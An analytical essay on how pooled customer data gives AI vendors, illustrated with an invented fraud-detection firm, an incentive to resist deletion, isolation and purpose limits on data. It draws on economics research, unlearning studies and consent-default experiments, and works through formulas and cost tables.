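# Cross-customer network effects as a structural pressure against AI data limits

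## Customer records, shared models and the limits placed on data

Many companies now rent AI software instead of building their own. A shop that wants to catch fraudulent payments, for example, subscribes to a fraud-detection service, sends the provider its payment records, and gets a warning when a payment looks wrong. The provider therefore holds the records of every subscribing shop. It can use each shop's records to serve that shop alone, or it can pool them, using data from one customer to serve the others.

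Pooling customers' data can make a product better. A thief may try a stolen card in a bookshop on Monday and in a shoe shop on Tuesday, and a service with data from both shops has a chance of catching on Tuesday what it missed on Monday. A product has a cross-customer network effect when each customer's data make it more valuable to the others. The payments company Stripe sells its fraud-detection product, Radar, on this basis. Stripe trains Radar's AI on data from millions of businesses and says there is a 92% chance that it has seen the card used for a charge before. That is a marketing figure and does not measure how much fraud the pooled data help catch, but few single shops could recognise such a large share of cards.

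Data limits are rules in laws, contracts and companies' own privacy promises that require data holders to delete records, keep each customer's data separate, or use data only for the purpose for which they collected it. Each of these limits can weaken a product that relies on pooled data.

### Vendor, customer and data subject

The vendor is the company that sells the AI product and holds the data. The customer is the business, public agency or individual that uses the product. The data subject is the person the records describe. For example, an invented vendor called Marlow sells fraud detection to shops. Marlow has a contract with each shop, and each shop has a contract of sorts with its shoppers, if only for a single sale. Marlow has no contract with the shoppers, most of whom will never have heard of it.

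Facewatch, a British company that sells face recognition to shops, shows how little connection a company can have with the people whose data it processes. Its system compares the face of everyone who walks into a subscribing shop with a database of people suspected of crime. Under Facewatch's *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, the shops must display signs at the entrance, and shoppers can also read the notice online. UK law lets shoppers object or ask for their data to be erased. But they have not negotiated terms with Facewatch and do not pay it, so they have no account to close.

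European law distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, from processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. According to *EDPB Controller-Processor Guidelines*, the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of guidance from a German state, one company can be a controller for some processing and a processor for the rest, and a contract cannot assign roles that contradict what the companies actually do. Marlow could well be a processor when it screens a shop's payments and a controller when it trains its own product on them.

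In California, data subjects usually make requests through the customer. A shopper may instead send a request directly to a service provider, which is roughly what Marlow would be. Under the rules of the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026), the provider can then either follow the shop's instructions for answering such requests or tell the shopper that it cannot act because it is a service provider.

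Someone who types into a consumer chatbot is both the customer and the data subject. *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (King and Saade, 2026) reports that six major US chatbot developers all train on customers' chats by default, and that at least two offer no way to opt out. In other cases, the customer is a business and the data subjects are the people it serves. In January 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, described a company that trains a language model and sells access to online stores, hotels and banks for their customer service chatbots. A hotel guest who complains to such a chatbot about a bill may be using a model run by a company the guest never chose.

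The customer and the data subject do not always want the same thing. The FTC staff pointed out that business customers may reveal internal documents, and that a vendor may be able to infer a customer's size and growth from its use of the service. A shop might be willing to put its shoppers' card records into a pool that reduces fraud but object strongly to anything that exposes its sales, while the shoppers might object to the pooling and not mind if the shop's sales were exposed.

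### The three data limits

A deletion limit requires a vendor to erase data after a set time, on request or when a contract ends. Marlow, for example, must erase a suspect's entry twelve months after the last incident. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits storage time to "a strict minimum", according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection*. The minimum depends on the data. Facewatch keeps a suspect's data for up to a year after the last recorded incident, or two years if the incident involved a weapon, an injury or a threat of either. It immediately deletes the face measurements of unmatched shoppers, but keeps images of detected faces for up to seven days.

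An isolation limit is a rule that one customer's data must not reach or benefit another customer. Under such a rule, Marlow must not let the bookshop's records reach the shoe shop or improve the shoe shop's service. The rule can be partial. In August 2022, Biometric Update reported that Facewatch shared suspects' images only with nearby subscribers, within 8 miles in London and up to 46 miles in the countryside.

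A purpose limit is a rule that a vendor may use data only for the purpose for which it collected the data. If Marlow collects card records to screen payments, it may not use them to sell advertisers a list of people who buy running shoes. The GDPR's version, which IDPC's *Data Protection Principles* reproduces for readers in Malta, requires companies to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and do nothing incompatible with those purposes afterwards. How much a purpose limit restricts a vendor depends on its wording. "To provide and improve our services" allows Marlow many more uses than "to detect fraud at this shop", because it lets Marlow use customer data to improve its own products. A clause that allows this is an improvement licence.

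### Lookup pools and learning pools

Marlow could pool its shops' data in two quite different ways.

A vendor could build a lookup pool, a shared list that lets customers search or receive each other's records. For example, each shop could upload the names, card numbers or photographs of people it suspects of fraud, and the other shops could search the list or get an alert when one of those people turns up.

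Or Marlow could train a shared model. It would collect payment records from all the shops, mark which payments turned out to be fraudulent, and run a training program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model separates fraudulent payments from honest ones reasonably well. Each shop would then send its new payments to the model and get back a risk score. This is a learning pool, in which customers' data train a model that all of them use, but no customer sees another's records.

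Facewatch runs a lookup pool with restricted access. When the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, closed an investigation of the company, it described the "shared national facial recognition watchlist" as a key element of the service (ICO 2023). Subscribers cannot browse the whole list. They see the incidents they uploaded, and when a suspect reported by someone else walks in, they receive that person's images, the type of offence and any warning about violence. More than 100 retailers used the system by July 2026, according to Asian Trader. By Stripe's description, its Radar service is a learning pool, since shops benefit from a model and do not get each other's files. But if a score depends on the stored history of one particular card, the vendor is doing a lookup on the shops' behalf, and deleting that history would weaken the score much as deleting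 an entry weakens a watchlist.

The same limit has different effects on the two kinds of pool, as Marlow's case shows.

| | Lookup pool (shared list of suspects) | Learning pool (shared fraud model) |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion limit | The entry disappears, and alerts about that person stop in every shop. | Marlow cannot train future models on the record. The model already in use carries on unchanged, unless the rule covers models too. |
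| Isolation limit | Sharing stops. Each shop keeps only its own list. | A ban on disclosure stops nothing, because no shop sees another's records. A ban on benefit stops the shared model, and Marlow must train one model per shop. |
| Purpose limit | If the purpose is protecting the shop that uploaded the entry, alerts to other shops stop. If it is preventing crime at all subscribing shops, alerts continue and other uses, such as marketing, stop. | If the purpose is screening one shop's payments, training a shared model stops. If it includes improving the service, training continues and unrelated products stop. |

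Data limits are easier to apply to a lookup pool than to a learning pool. Someone can check whether an entry is on a lookup pool's list, and can see when an alert reaches the wrong shop. In a learning pool, the records may never leave the vendor, so a rule against disclosure can leave the arrangement unchanged. The technology-law writer Evan Brown gives the example of a manufacturer that lets a vendor learn from twenty years of equipment-failure records. The vendor removes names and serial numbers, and no rival ever sees a file. But Brown (2026) argues in *Customer data for AI use* that a rival may still get a better way of spotting the same failures, because the vendor's general product has absorbed the manufacturer's methods. Brown calls this a "knowledge leak" and observes that many contract safeguards cover possession, disclosure and retention but not what a system may learn.

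California's rules make a distinction close to the one between the two pools. A company that sends marketing emails for businesses may study how people respond to one client's emails and use what it learns to improve its service for all clients, but it may not use that client's address list to send emails for another client. The California Privacy Protection Agency also lets a service provider use personal information to detect fraud and security incidents, even if the contract does not mention it, as long as the use is necessary and proportionate. A vendor like Marlow would therefore have more freedom to use its database than a marketing software vendor with the same data.

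### Deleting a record and removing its effect

Suppose three shops report monthly fraud losses of £200, £300 and £500, and Marlow stores the three figures and their total, £1,000. The third shop leaves and Marlow erases its figure, but the total still includes that £500. To remove the record's effect as well, Marlow has to subtract £500 from the total. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a sum of this kind to explain what it would mean to delete data from something computed from that data.

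A trained model is like the total, except that nobody can subtract a record from it. During training, each record slightly changes a very large number of parameters, and each change depends on the ones before it. The finished model runs without the records, so Marlow could erase every payment record it holds and the model would score payments exactly as before. No method can cleanly find and delete one training example inside a model's parameters, according to Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. The sure way to remove a record's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it, which is often prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Researchers have developed cheaper, mostly approximate methods, known as machine unlearning.

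The retrained model is also the standard for judging removal, which has worked if the resulting model is indistinguishable from one trained on the same data without the deleted records. The conference paper *Position* (2026) applies this definition to skills. If a developer must remove the influence of mathematical reasoning data it had no right to use, the model should also lose the mathematical ability that data produced, unless a model trained without the data would have had it anyway. Similarly, if Marlow's model learned from the bookshop alone that a run of small gift-card purchases tends to come before a large theft, removing the bookshop's influence means losing that warning sign. If forty other shops show the same pattern, Marlow loses nothing. Removing one shopper's records will usually make no visible difference, while removing a large customer's might.

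Bogen and colleagues point out that even after retraining, a model can produce something that resembles the deleted material by inferring it from what remains. Removal can also expose the data being removed. Anyone who saw Marlow's total before and after the third shop left can work out that shop's losses to the pound. For some tasks, the remaining participants' data is also at risk. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* proves that an attacker who controls a few participants can reconstruct nearly all the training data if the deletion method meets a certain standard, which perfect retraining does.

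Vendors often promise to stop training on a customer's data without promising to undo the training already done. LinkedIn's members can switch off the use of their data for training its content-generating AI, but Fortune (2024) quoted the company's statement that opting out "does not affect training that has already taken place". A year later, Windows Latest's *LinkedIn AI training on personal data* (2025) found the same wording in a support document and the setting already on in an account created in the United States.

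Some companies delete both the data and the models trained on it. Clarifai, which makes face recognition software, obtained nearly three million user photos from the dating site OkCupid in 2014, in breach of OkCupid's privacy policy. *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Clarifai confirmed in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, and Clarifai did not say how long the models had been in use. In earlier cases, the FTC ordered companies to delete models built on unlawfully obtained data. The FTC may be moving away from that remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador placed data and algorithm deletion among "the more extreme measures".

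### The claim about incentives

The claim examined here is that a vendor whose product improves with pooled data loses some product quality whenever a data limit applies, and so has a lasting incentive to avoid, weaken or reinterpret the limit. This pressure is structural because it comes from how the product creates value, so it persists no matter who runs the company.

FTC staff came close to this claim in a February 2024 post. They wrote that companies developing AI face "a potential conflict of interest" between the business value of user data and their existing privacy commitments, that some might be tempted to rewrite their terms quietly, and that users who find it hard to switch services may have little recourse. The post supports its warning with past cases but does not estimate how strong the incentive is. The warning is also broader than the claim here, since companies can want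 more data for many reasons and the claim concerns only cases in which one customer's data improve what another customer gets.

The network-effect argument is about incentives, and by itself it is not evidence of misconduct. Marlow's managers could feel pressure to pool data every quarter and still keep every promise they made, perhaps because strict limits help them win customers. A broken promise also does not prove that the incentive to pool data was the cause. OkCupid's founders were investors in Clarifai, which explains the handover of the photos at least as well as any network effect does.

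To show that the claim holds for a given product, the evidence has to establish the gain from pooling, how much of that gain a particular limit removes, and the vendor's power to loosen the limit. The gain is the improvement a customer gets from other customers' data, beyond what its own data would provide. If Marlow's model does just as well on the shoe shop's records alone, there is no gain to protect. A rule that erases only very old fraud records could remove almost none of the gain, while a rule that forbids any shared model could remove nearly all of it. Marlow's power to loosen the limit depends on whether the shops notice when it rewrites its terms, whether they can leave, and whether a regulator steps in.

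## Why a product can improve as more customers join

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The telephone is the standard example. The first subscriber has nobody to call, and each new subscriber gives all the others one more person to reach, even if the handsets and wires never change. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) observed that many products have this property and that it can arise in several ways.

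The effect can also run between two groups, as when buyers want a marketplace with many sellers and sellers want one with many buyers. Craigslist, an American site for classified advertisements, has no ratings or reviews and does little more than bring buyers and sellers together. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, puts its 2021 revenue at about $660 million, with 50 employees.

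With Marlow's fraud detection, by contrast, the bookshop has no wish to deal with the shoe shop and may not know it is a customer. The bookshop benefits only if Marlow learns something from the shoe shop's payments that also helps it judge the bookshop's. The benefit therefore depends on how much there is to learn and how well Marlow learns it.

### Learning across customers and within one customer

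The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright call this process data-enabled learning and divide it into two kinds. Across-user learning uses data from some customers to improve the product for others. For example, Google Maps predicts traffic better for every driver when more drivers use it. Within-user learning improves the product only for the customer who supplied the data. For example, a Nest thermostat learns when one household likes the heating on, which doesn't help it heat other homes.

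Only across-user learning creates a cross-customer network effect. Within-user learning gives a customer a reason to stay, because a rival's product would have to start from scratch, but it does not improve the product for anyone else. Some AI products deliberately offer only within-user learning. Hagiu gives the example of ChatGPT Enterprise, where a company's customised model improves as its employees use it, but nothing it learns from them reaches the general model.

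Hagiu also notes that an ordinary network effect depends on current users, while across-user learning depends on past customers as well. Telephone subscribers can no longer call someone who cancels, but Marlow's model keeps what it learned from a shop's payments after the shop cancels its contract.

### How much each new customer adds

Suppose Marlow's model misjudges a share of payments given by

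error = 0.02 + 2/√n

where n is the number of payment records in its training data. The numbers are invented, but the shape is common. The first term is a floor of 2% that more records cannot lower, perhaps because some stolen-card payments look exactly like honest ones. The second term is the error that comes from having seen too few examples. It shrinks with the square root of n, so Marlow needs four times as many records to halve it.

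Each shop supplies 10,000 records a year. A shop on its own gets an error of 0.02 + 2/100, or 4.0%. If 100 shops pool their records, n is a million, its square root is 1,000, and the error falls to 0.02 + 2/1,000, or 2.2%.

| Shops in the pool | Records in a year | Error | Mistakes per shop in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 4.0% | 400 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 2.63% | 263 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 220 |
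| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 2.06% | 206 |
| 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 2.02% | 202 |

When the customer base grows from one shop to 100, each shop has 180 fewer mistakes a year. Growth from 100 to 1,000 reduces that number by another 14. The first shop has about 59 fewer mistakes a year once a second joins, but when the 101st joins, each of the others has roughly one fewer mistake every ten years.

Colla Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, derives a curve of this kind from basic statistics. In his simplest case, a firm predicts an outcome from one characteristic that it can observe. For large samples, the value of n records is about

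Sσ² / (1 + (1/n)(1/S − 1))

where σ² measures how much the outcome varies and S, between 0 and 1, measures how much of that variation the characteristic could ever explain. As n grows, the bottom of the fraction approaches 1 and the value approaches its ceiling, Sσ². More records give the firm a better estimate of how the characteristic and the outcome are related, but they do not make the characteristic itself more informative. The gap to the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, which is faster than in Marlow's formula.

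A firm can raise the ceiling by observing more about each case. Marlow might record the device used for a payment as well as the amount and the time. Colla Rizzi finds that more records and better analysis reinforce each other when a firm has little of either, and can substitute for each other when it has plenty of both. He points to Google Translate, which came to depend less on specialised data after adopting neural networks that could transfer knowledge from one language to another.

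The flattening curve also means that small customers gain the most from a pool. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) describes a similar pattern from fieldwork on data buying for AI. It reports that young companies usually have little data and that each extra batch of medical images or studies noticeably improves their products.

Marlow's formula can overstate the benefit of pooling because it assumes a shoe shop's record is as useful to the bookshop as one of its own. If thieves rob the two shops differently, the gain is smaller. Finding where a real product falls on such a curve requires measurement.

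The formula may also understate the gain, because a small improvement in accuracy can matter a lot. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, use the example of Mobileye, whose system warns drivers of collisions. A moderate amount of driving data might make such a system 90% accurate, but it would need far more to reach 99% or 99.99%, and those last few points decide whether people can trust it with their lives. Hagiu and Wright call the rare situations behind them edge cases. Edge cases hardly matter for film recommendations. For Marlow, an edge case might be an unusual scam that hits any given shop once in twenty years, and only a large pool of data is likely to contain examples of it.

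### When a lead in data lasts

A vendor with more data has a better product, a better product attracts more customers, and more customers bring more data. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) built a model to find out when this cycle keeps the leading vendor ahead. The *RAND Journal of Economics* published their article of the same name in 2023.

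In the model, an incumbent and an entrant compete on price in every period, forever. In each period, all customers buy from whichever firm offers the better deal. A product's value is its standalone value, which is its value without learning, plus a learning value. The learning value rises with the number of periods in which the firm has already won the market, until it reaches a ceiling.

Either firm may sell below cost. Winning customers today brings data, and so a better product tomorrow, and it also denies that data to the rival. Each firm will therefore subsidise customers by as much as the future advantage is worth to it. Hagiu and Wright work backwards from the point at which both firms have learned all they can and find a simple rule. The entrant wins if and only if

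s_E + L_E ≥ s_I + L_I

Here s is a firm's standalone value, and the subscripts E and I stand for the entrant and the incumbent. L is an average of the learning values the firm would offer in all future periods if it won every one of them, with nearer periods counting for more:

L = (1 − δ)(f(N) + δf(N+1) + δ²f(N+2) + …)

N is the number of periods the firm has won so far, f is its learning curve, and δ is what a pound due next period is worth today.

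Suppose Marlow has finished learning, and its learning is worth £10 a month to each customer. An entrant has learned nothing yet, but each month of sales would add £2 to the value of its product, up to the same £10. With δ at 0.95, L is £10 for Marlow and about £8.60 for the entrant. The entrant can therefore take the market with a standalone value only about £1.40 higher, even though Marlow's learning makes its product £10 better today. The entrant would catch up in five months, and it can afford to subsidise customers until then. If it learned at 50p a month, it would need 20 months to catch up and a standalone advantage of about £3.90. If it still learned at £2 a month but had a better algorithm with a ceiling of £12, its L would be about £10.07, and it would win without any standalone advantage.

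An incumbent's lead lasts when an entrant's product must improve a great deal to catch up and cannot become better than the incumbent's. Once a firm wins customers, it keeps winning them because each period adds to its data.

Many products need a minimum amount of data before learning helps at all, so their learning curve is S-shaped, starting flat, turning steep, then flattening again. A technical advance that lets both an incumbent and an entrant learn from fewer customers helps the incumbent if neither has reached the steep part, because its head start becomes useful sooner. If both are already on the steep part, the advance helps the entrant, because the incumbent has less time to benefit from its lead.

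In this model, the firm that creates more total value always wins, even though its advantage is self-reinforcing. Customers consider only today's offer, but each firm's subsidy reflects what its product will become, so the firm with the better long-run product can make the better offer now.

Customers may not share in the gain. The winner only has to match what the loser would offer, and the loser offers less as it falls further behind. The winner's later learning therefore leaves customers no better off, and sometimes worse off. Price competition in real markets is rarely this stark, and some of the gain would probably reach customers. But the result suggests that a vendor can keep much of the value of pooled customer data.

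Hagiu and Wright also compare within-user and across-user learning on identical learning curves. The same firm wins either way, but it earns more when it learns across customers. When learning is within-user, customers foresee that buying now will make them more dependent on the vendor later, so they want a lower price in return. They have no reason to ask for that discount when learning is across-user, because no single customer's choice affects the vendor's future position. Given the choice, a vendor would therefore prefer across-user learning, which requires pooling customers' data.

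Requiring the incumbent to share its data helps customers if the entrant is far enough behind, but can hurt them if the entrant is close to winning on its own. An entrant that expects to receive the data for free has less reason to compete for customers beforehand.

### What customers expect other customers to do

In the basic version of the model, customers don't have to guess what others will do, since they can pick the better offer today and switch tomorrow at no cost. Their guesses matter when the product improves while they use it, or when they pay once and use it for years, because its future quality then depends on who else buys it.

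Customers' expectations about each other also matter when a product both learns from all its customers and adapts to each one, even if the product is free. A search engine, for example, improves with everyone's searches and also learns each user's preferences. Users who switch lose that personalization, so they want to settle early on the engine they expect most people to choose. If everyone expects most people to stay with Google, a slightly better rival won't win them over. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from a real network effect for this reason, although users can switch to Bing for free.

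Expectations can protect an incumbent only up to a limit. The entrant has to be better by δ times the smaller of two amounts: the most that across-user learning can add, and the average value of within-user learning to a customer who starts fresh and stays. If pooled data can add at most £10 a month, personal data averages £3 and δ is 0.95, the incumbent's protection is worth £2.85 a month. If either amount is zero, expectations don't protect the incumbent.

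### Why learning from data is often the weaker effect

Hagiu and Wright (2021) argue in *Data-enabled learning* that people often credit data with a strength that comes from ordinary network effects, since companies such as Amazon, Facebook and Google have both kinds of effect. They give four reasons why the data effect tends to be weaker, and they do not think that data usually locks competitors out of a market.

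Competitors can get data from sources other than their own customers. A new telephone network has to win subscribers, but a new fraud detection company might buy records or write a better algorithm. The Japanese start-up VAAK trained software to spot shoplifting on 100,000 hours of shop surveillance footage. Other start-ups could get similar footage fairly easily, so VAAK's lasting advantage depends on how much it learns from each additional shop, which may not be much.

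The advantage a product gains by learning from customer data also tends to run out. Smart thermostats learn a household's habits quickly, which helps to explain why Nest faces strong competition from ecobee and Honeywell. Speech recognition software once had to adapt to each speaker's voice, and the leading product improved the longer one person used it. Public datasets and better algorithms have since allowed many companies to sell systems that need little or no such training. By contrast, each person who joins a telephone network gives the other users one more person to call, however large the network is.

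Expectations also have a weaker effect. People can see that their friends use a messaging app, but few see how other customers' data improves a product, so customers tend to compare products as they are today. That makes it easier for an entrant to win them over.

The last reason is that learning takes work, since a firm has to keep gathering, cleaning and securing data and improving its algorithms. One of the two economists remembers Scott Cook, a founder of the software company Intuit, saying that products with ordinary network effects, by contrast, "get better while I sleep".

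A data advantage can fail in other ways. Customers may not care about the feature that the data improves. Smart televisions collect a lot of data on what people watch, but buyers choose them for picture quality and screen size. Rivals can copy any improvement they can see. Data can also go out of date. If thieves change their methods every few months, Marlow's old records are of little use, and its advantage comes from having many current customers.

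Some products avoid most of these problems. TikTok's recommendations are a main reason for its success, and nobody else has a good substitute for its data on what its users like. Marlow is probably in between, since payment records are harder to obtain than shop footage.

These reasons concern whether a lead lasts. They are weaker evidence of whether a vendor wants to pool data, because a vendor with a fragile lead may want to very much. In the worked example, growing from ten shops to 100 can cut a vendor's error by 0.43 percentage points, while growing from 1,000 to 10,000 can cut it by only 0.04 points. The incentive to pool can therefore be strongest for young vendors, which have the least power over their customers.

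### Lookup pools and coverage

A lookup pool behaves more like a telephone network. Hagiu and Wright class restaurant reviews on Yelp and hotel reviews on TripAdvisor as ordinary network effects, because users share the information directly and the company does not have to learn anything from it. By the same test, a shared list of suspects produces an ordinary network effect. Each entry helps only with the suspect it lists, so even a million entries cannot help recognise a thief whom nobody has reported.

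The value of a lookup pool therefore depends on its coverage, the share of relevant records it contains. Suppose shops report suspects to a shared list, and searches are equally likely to concern any shop's suspects. If a quarter of the shops stay out, a quarter of the searches that would have found a match find nothing, whatever the size of the pool. That is 250 missed matches a year with 100 shops and 1,000 possible matches, and 25,000 with 10,000 shops and 100,000 possible matches. In the learning pool, by contrast, losing a quarter of 1,000 shops would raise the error only from 2.06% to 2.07%.

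Real searches are not spread evenly. Most shoplifters probably steal close to home, and Facewatch shares suspects' images only with nearby subscribers. So a shop in Leeds would lose a lot if the shop next door left the pool but almost nothing if a shop in Cornwall did. The loss would also exceed a quarter if the shops that stayed out had the most thefts.

### When the customers are rivals

A bookshop and a shoe shop can share a fraud model without taking sales from each other, but two bookshops may be competitors. Suppose a large chain supplies a million records a year and 100 small bookshops supply 10,000 each. With only its own records, the chain has an error of 2.2%, and each small shop has an error of 4.0%. If they pool all two million records, everyone has an error of 2.14%. The chain's error falls by 0.06 percentage points, but it loses its 1.8-point lead over the small shops.

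In *Cooperate to Compete*, Nguyen, Huynh and Pham (2026) study firms that train a model together while competing for the same customers. They note that a firm with a lot of data may help its rivals and get nothing in return. Several other theory papers from 2026 examine when such firms will share anyway.

Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026), in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, set aside rivalry and consider only effort. Collecting data takes effort, and each participant benefits from all the data it can use. If everyone shares everything, each participant is tempted to collect little and rely on what the others collect. A common remedy is a reciprocity rule, which lets only contributors draw on the pool. Hakim and colleagues propose a stricter rule with no common pool, in which each pair of participants swaps records one for one, up to the size of the smaller collection. If three shops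 collect 10, 6 and 2 records, the first ends up with all 18, the second with 14 and the third with 6. Collecting one more record brings a shop an extra record from every shop that has collected more. Hakim and colleagues prove that this game has a best stable outcome, and that no other pattern of collecting and sharing could make one participant better off than in that outcome without making another worse off.

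This problem is milder for Marlow, whose shops produce payment records simply by trading, than for a shared list of suspects, which requires somebody in each shop to review the footage and write up the incident.

Competition can remove the gain from sharing data. Tong and Manea (2026), in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, model firms that use machines, such as warehouse robots, that become more productive as they generate data. If prices are fixed, pooling the data always leaves the firms better off in total. If the firms sell in the same market, pooling makes them all more productive, so output rises and the price falls. For example, if pooling raises total output from 100 units to 120 and the price drops from £10 to £9, the industry's revenue rises from £1,000 to £1,080, and the firms will share. If the price drops to £8, revenue falls to £960, and they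 will not.

Tong and Manea prove this rule for firms whose number of machines is fixed. In simulations where firms choose how many machines to buy, sharing is still profitable when demand is elastic (extra output lowers the price only a little), but not when the market cannot absorb more output. They also find that sharing with a rival hurts a firm more when the learning curve stays steep for longer, because the shared data keeps strengthening the rival. If the curve flattens early, the pool is less valuable but also less risky to join.

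Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026) are more optimistic about data sharing in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*. The firms in their model compete on the quality of their predictions, as hotel booking sites do, and do not set the prices. Better predictions help more visitors find something they want to buy, so sharing data can increase total sales without lowering the price. They prove that there is always a sharing arrangement that leaves every firm better off than no sharing.

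They also designed a contract under which every firm's profit grows by the same percentage. The largest firm receives everyone else's data, and the smaller firms receive just enough to preserve the ratios between the firms' accuracies, so nobody loses market share to another member. They tested the contract in simulations with booking data from the travel site Expedia, dividing 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary firms. Profits rose by between 8% and 68%, with the largest gains when the prediction was hard and the firms started with similar amounts of data. A single firm could raise its profit by at most 0.04% by hiding some of its data, and two firms doing so at the same time could raise theirs by at most 1.4%. The size of the gains depends on an assumed formula for how customers choose between sites.

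A shared model like Marlow's cannot work this way, because every customer gets the same accuracy. Marlow would have to give the chain a better model than the small shops, or charge the chain less.

Members may leave an arrangement that benefits everyone if they could do better on their own. Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, call an exchange stable if no group could leave, share only among themselves, and all end up with more of the market. Suppose three equal firms compete and every customer goes to the most accurate. If all three share everything, each gets a third of the market. If only two share, they get half each, and neither has a reason to let the third in. Tang and colleagues prove that a stable exchange always exists in such winner-take-all markets, though in this example it excludes the third firm.

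In most markets, though, a slightly worse firm still keeps some customers. The third firm can then offer the first all of its data in return for a small part of the first firm's data. The first becomes the most accurate of the three, the third gains some customers, and the club breaks up. Tang and colleagues show that in these markets there may be no stable exchange. Full sharing is fairly close to stable, however. When market share is proportional to accuracy and there are many firms, no breakaway group can raise the share of all its members by more than about 21%. A stable exchange does exist if every group has to split its revenue equally.

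These models describe firms that hold their own data and can take it elsewhere. Marlow's customers mostly cannot, because Marlow holds the records and trains the model, and each shop can only accept its terms or leave. Tong and Manea treat the vendor as a passive supplier, but suggest that a more realistic vendor might sell cheaply at first to gather data sooner. A vendor that sells to every rival also does not mind which of them wins. When the bookshop chain loses its lead over the small shops, Marlow has a better product to sell to all 101 customers. The customer whose data would add most to the pool may therefore have the strongest reason to want an isolation limit.

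## How a data limit becomes a cost to the vendor

Marlow now has 100 shops, each with 10,000 payments a year. Its shared model misjudges 2.2% of them, or 220 payments a year at each shop. Suppose a mistake costs a shop £20 on average, either because a thief gets the goods or because an honest shopper gives up. Marlow can use the error formula to calculate the cost of each data limit.

| Rule | Records Marlow can learn from | Error | Extra mistakes per shop in a year | Extra cost across 100 shops |
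|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000,000 | 2.20% | 0 | £0 |
| 10% of shops opt out | 900,000 | 2.21% | 1 | £2,000 |
| Delete after one month | 83,000 | 2.69% | 49 | £99,000 |
| Only 5% of shops opt in | 50,000 | 2.89% | 69 | £139,000 |
| Full isolation | 10,000 per shop | 4.00% | 180 | £360,000 |

If a purpose limit lets Marlow use each shop's records only to screen that shop's payments, it costs Marlow as much as full isolation, because it also rules out a shared model. Deleting records after a month removes more than nine-tenths of the data but costs only about a quarter as much. Deletion would cost even less if thieves changed their methods every few weeks.

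The shops bear these costs at first. Marlow loses revenue if it could have charged for the extra accuracy, or if shops leave for a vendor that still pools data. A limit therefore hurts Marlow more if no other vendor accepts it. In that case, Marlow might have to cut its price by as much as £3,600 a year to keep a shop from joining a rival that pools. If the law binds every vendor, no rival can offer the lower error rate. Cong and Mayer (2023), in *Antitrust, Regulation, and User Union in the Era of Digital Platforms*, model two competing platforms and find that privacy rules have no material effect, because the platforms pass the extra cost on in higher prices. A ban on pooling would have a larger effect because it would also make the product worse.

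Each limit also adds more error when the other is in place. If Marlow both isolates its shops and deletes records after a month, each shop's model has only about 830 records and an error of 8.9%. The one-month rule adds half a percentage point to the error when Marlow pools its shops' records and almost five points when it doesn't. A vendor that accepts one limit therefore has more reason to resist the other.

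### Why the default matters more than the choice

Shops have a choice under both the opt-out and opt-in rules in the table, but the opt-out rule costs Marlow £2,000 and the opt-in rule costs it £139,000. The difference comes from the shops that do nothing, because Marlow can use their data only under the opt-out rule. Under the opt-in rule, Marlow would need 44 of its 100 shops to sign up to get the error down to 2.3%.

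People often accept the default, even when hundreds of dollars are at stake. *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* describes a 1993 study of car insurance in which about 20% of customers took extra cover when they had to opt in, and about 75% kept it when they had to opt out.

Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal*, found a wider gap among 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites. Some website platforms tell AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to use a site for training by default. Between 60% and 95% of the sites on those platforms carried the opt-out. Where owners had to switch it on, at most 2.1% did. If Marlow's shops changed defaults as rarely as those owners, an opt-out rule would keep about 98 of them in the pool and an opt-in rule would bring in two, with errors of 2.20% and 3.41% respectively. The comparison is loose, because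 site owners choose their platforms and may have had other reasons to differ.

Many people agree to share data when asked directly. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, paid US internet users to install a browser extension that showed them randomly chosen cookie banners for a week. When the banner was neutral, people accepted all cookies in 61% of their choices during ordinary browsing. If 61 of Marlow's shops said yes to an equally plain question, its error would be 2.26%. An opt-in rule therefore hurts the vendor mainly when the question sits in a settings menu that few people open.

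The same experiment shows why a vendor might prefer not to ask plainly. Closing the banner without choosing was the second most common response. Most American sites treat this as acceptance, but 52.2% of participants wrongly believed that it rejected cookies. Hiding the "reject" button behind an extra click cut rejections by 17.8% on sites the researchers assigned and by 9.4% in ordinary browsing. Changing the colours or order of the buttons made little difference. Shop managers signing a contract may read more carefully than people trying to reach a web page.

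An opt-out default isn't always bad for the people it covers. Farronato and colleagues estimate that, among rules that ask separately on every site, consumers do best with a clear banner that accepts cookies if they ignore it, largely because many of them would accept anyway. Consumers would do much better even than that if they could choose once in their browser. These estimates leave out any effect of one person's data on others.

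Defaults affect deletion too. In the *Sharing Is Daring* experiment, people tended to leave their information in place even though deleting it cost them little. A promise to delete on request would therefore cost Marlow almost nothing, while automatic deletion after a month would cost £99,000.

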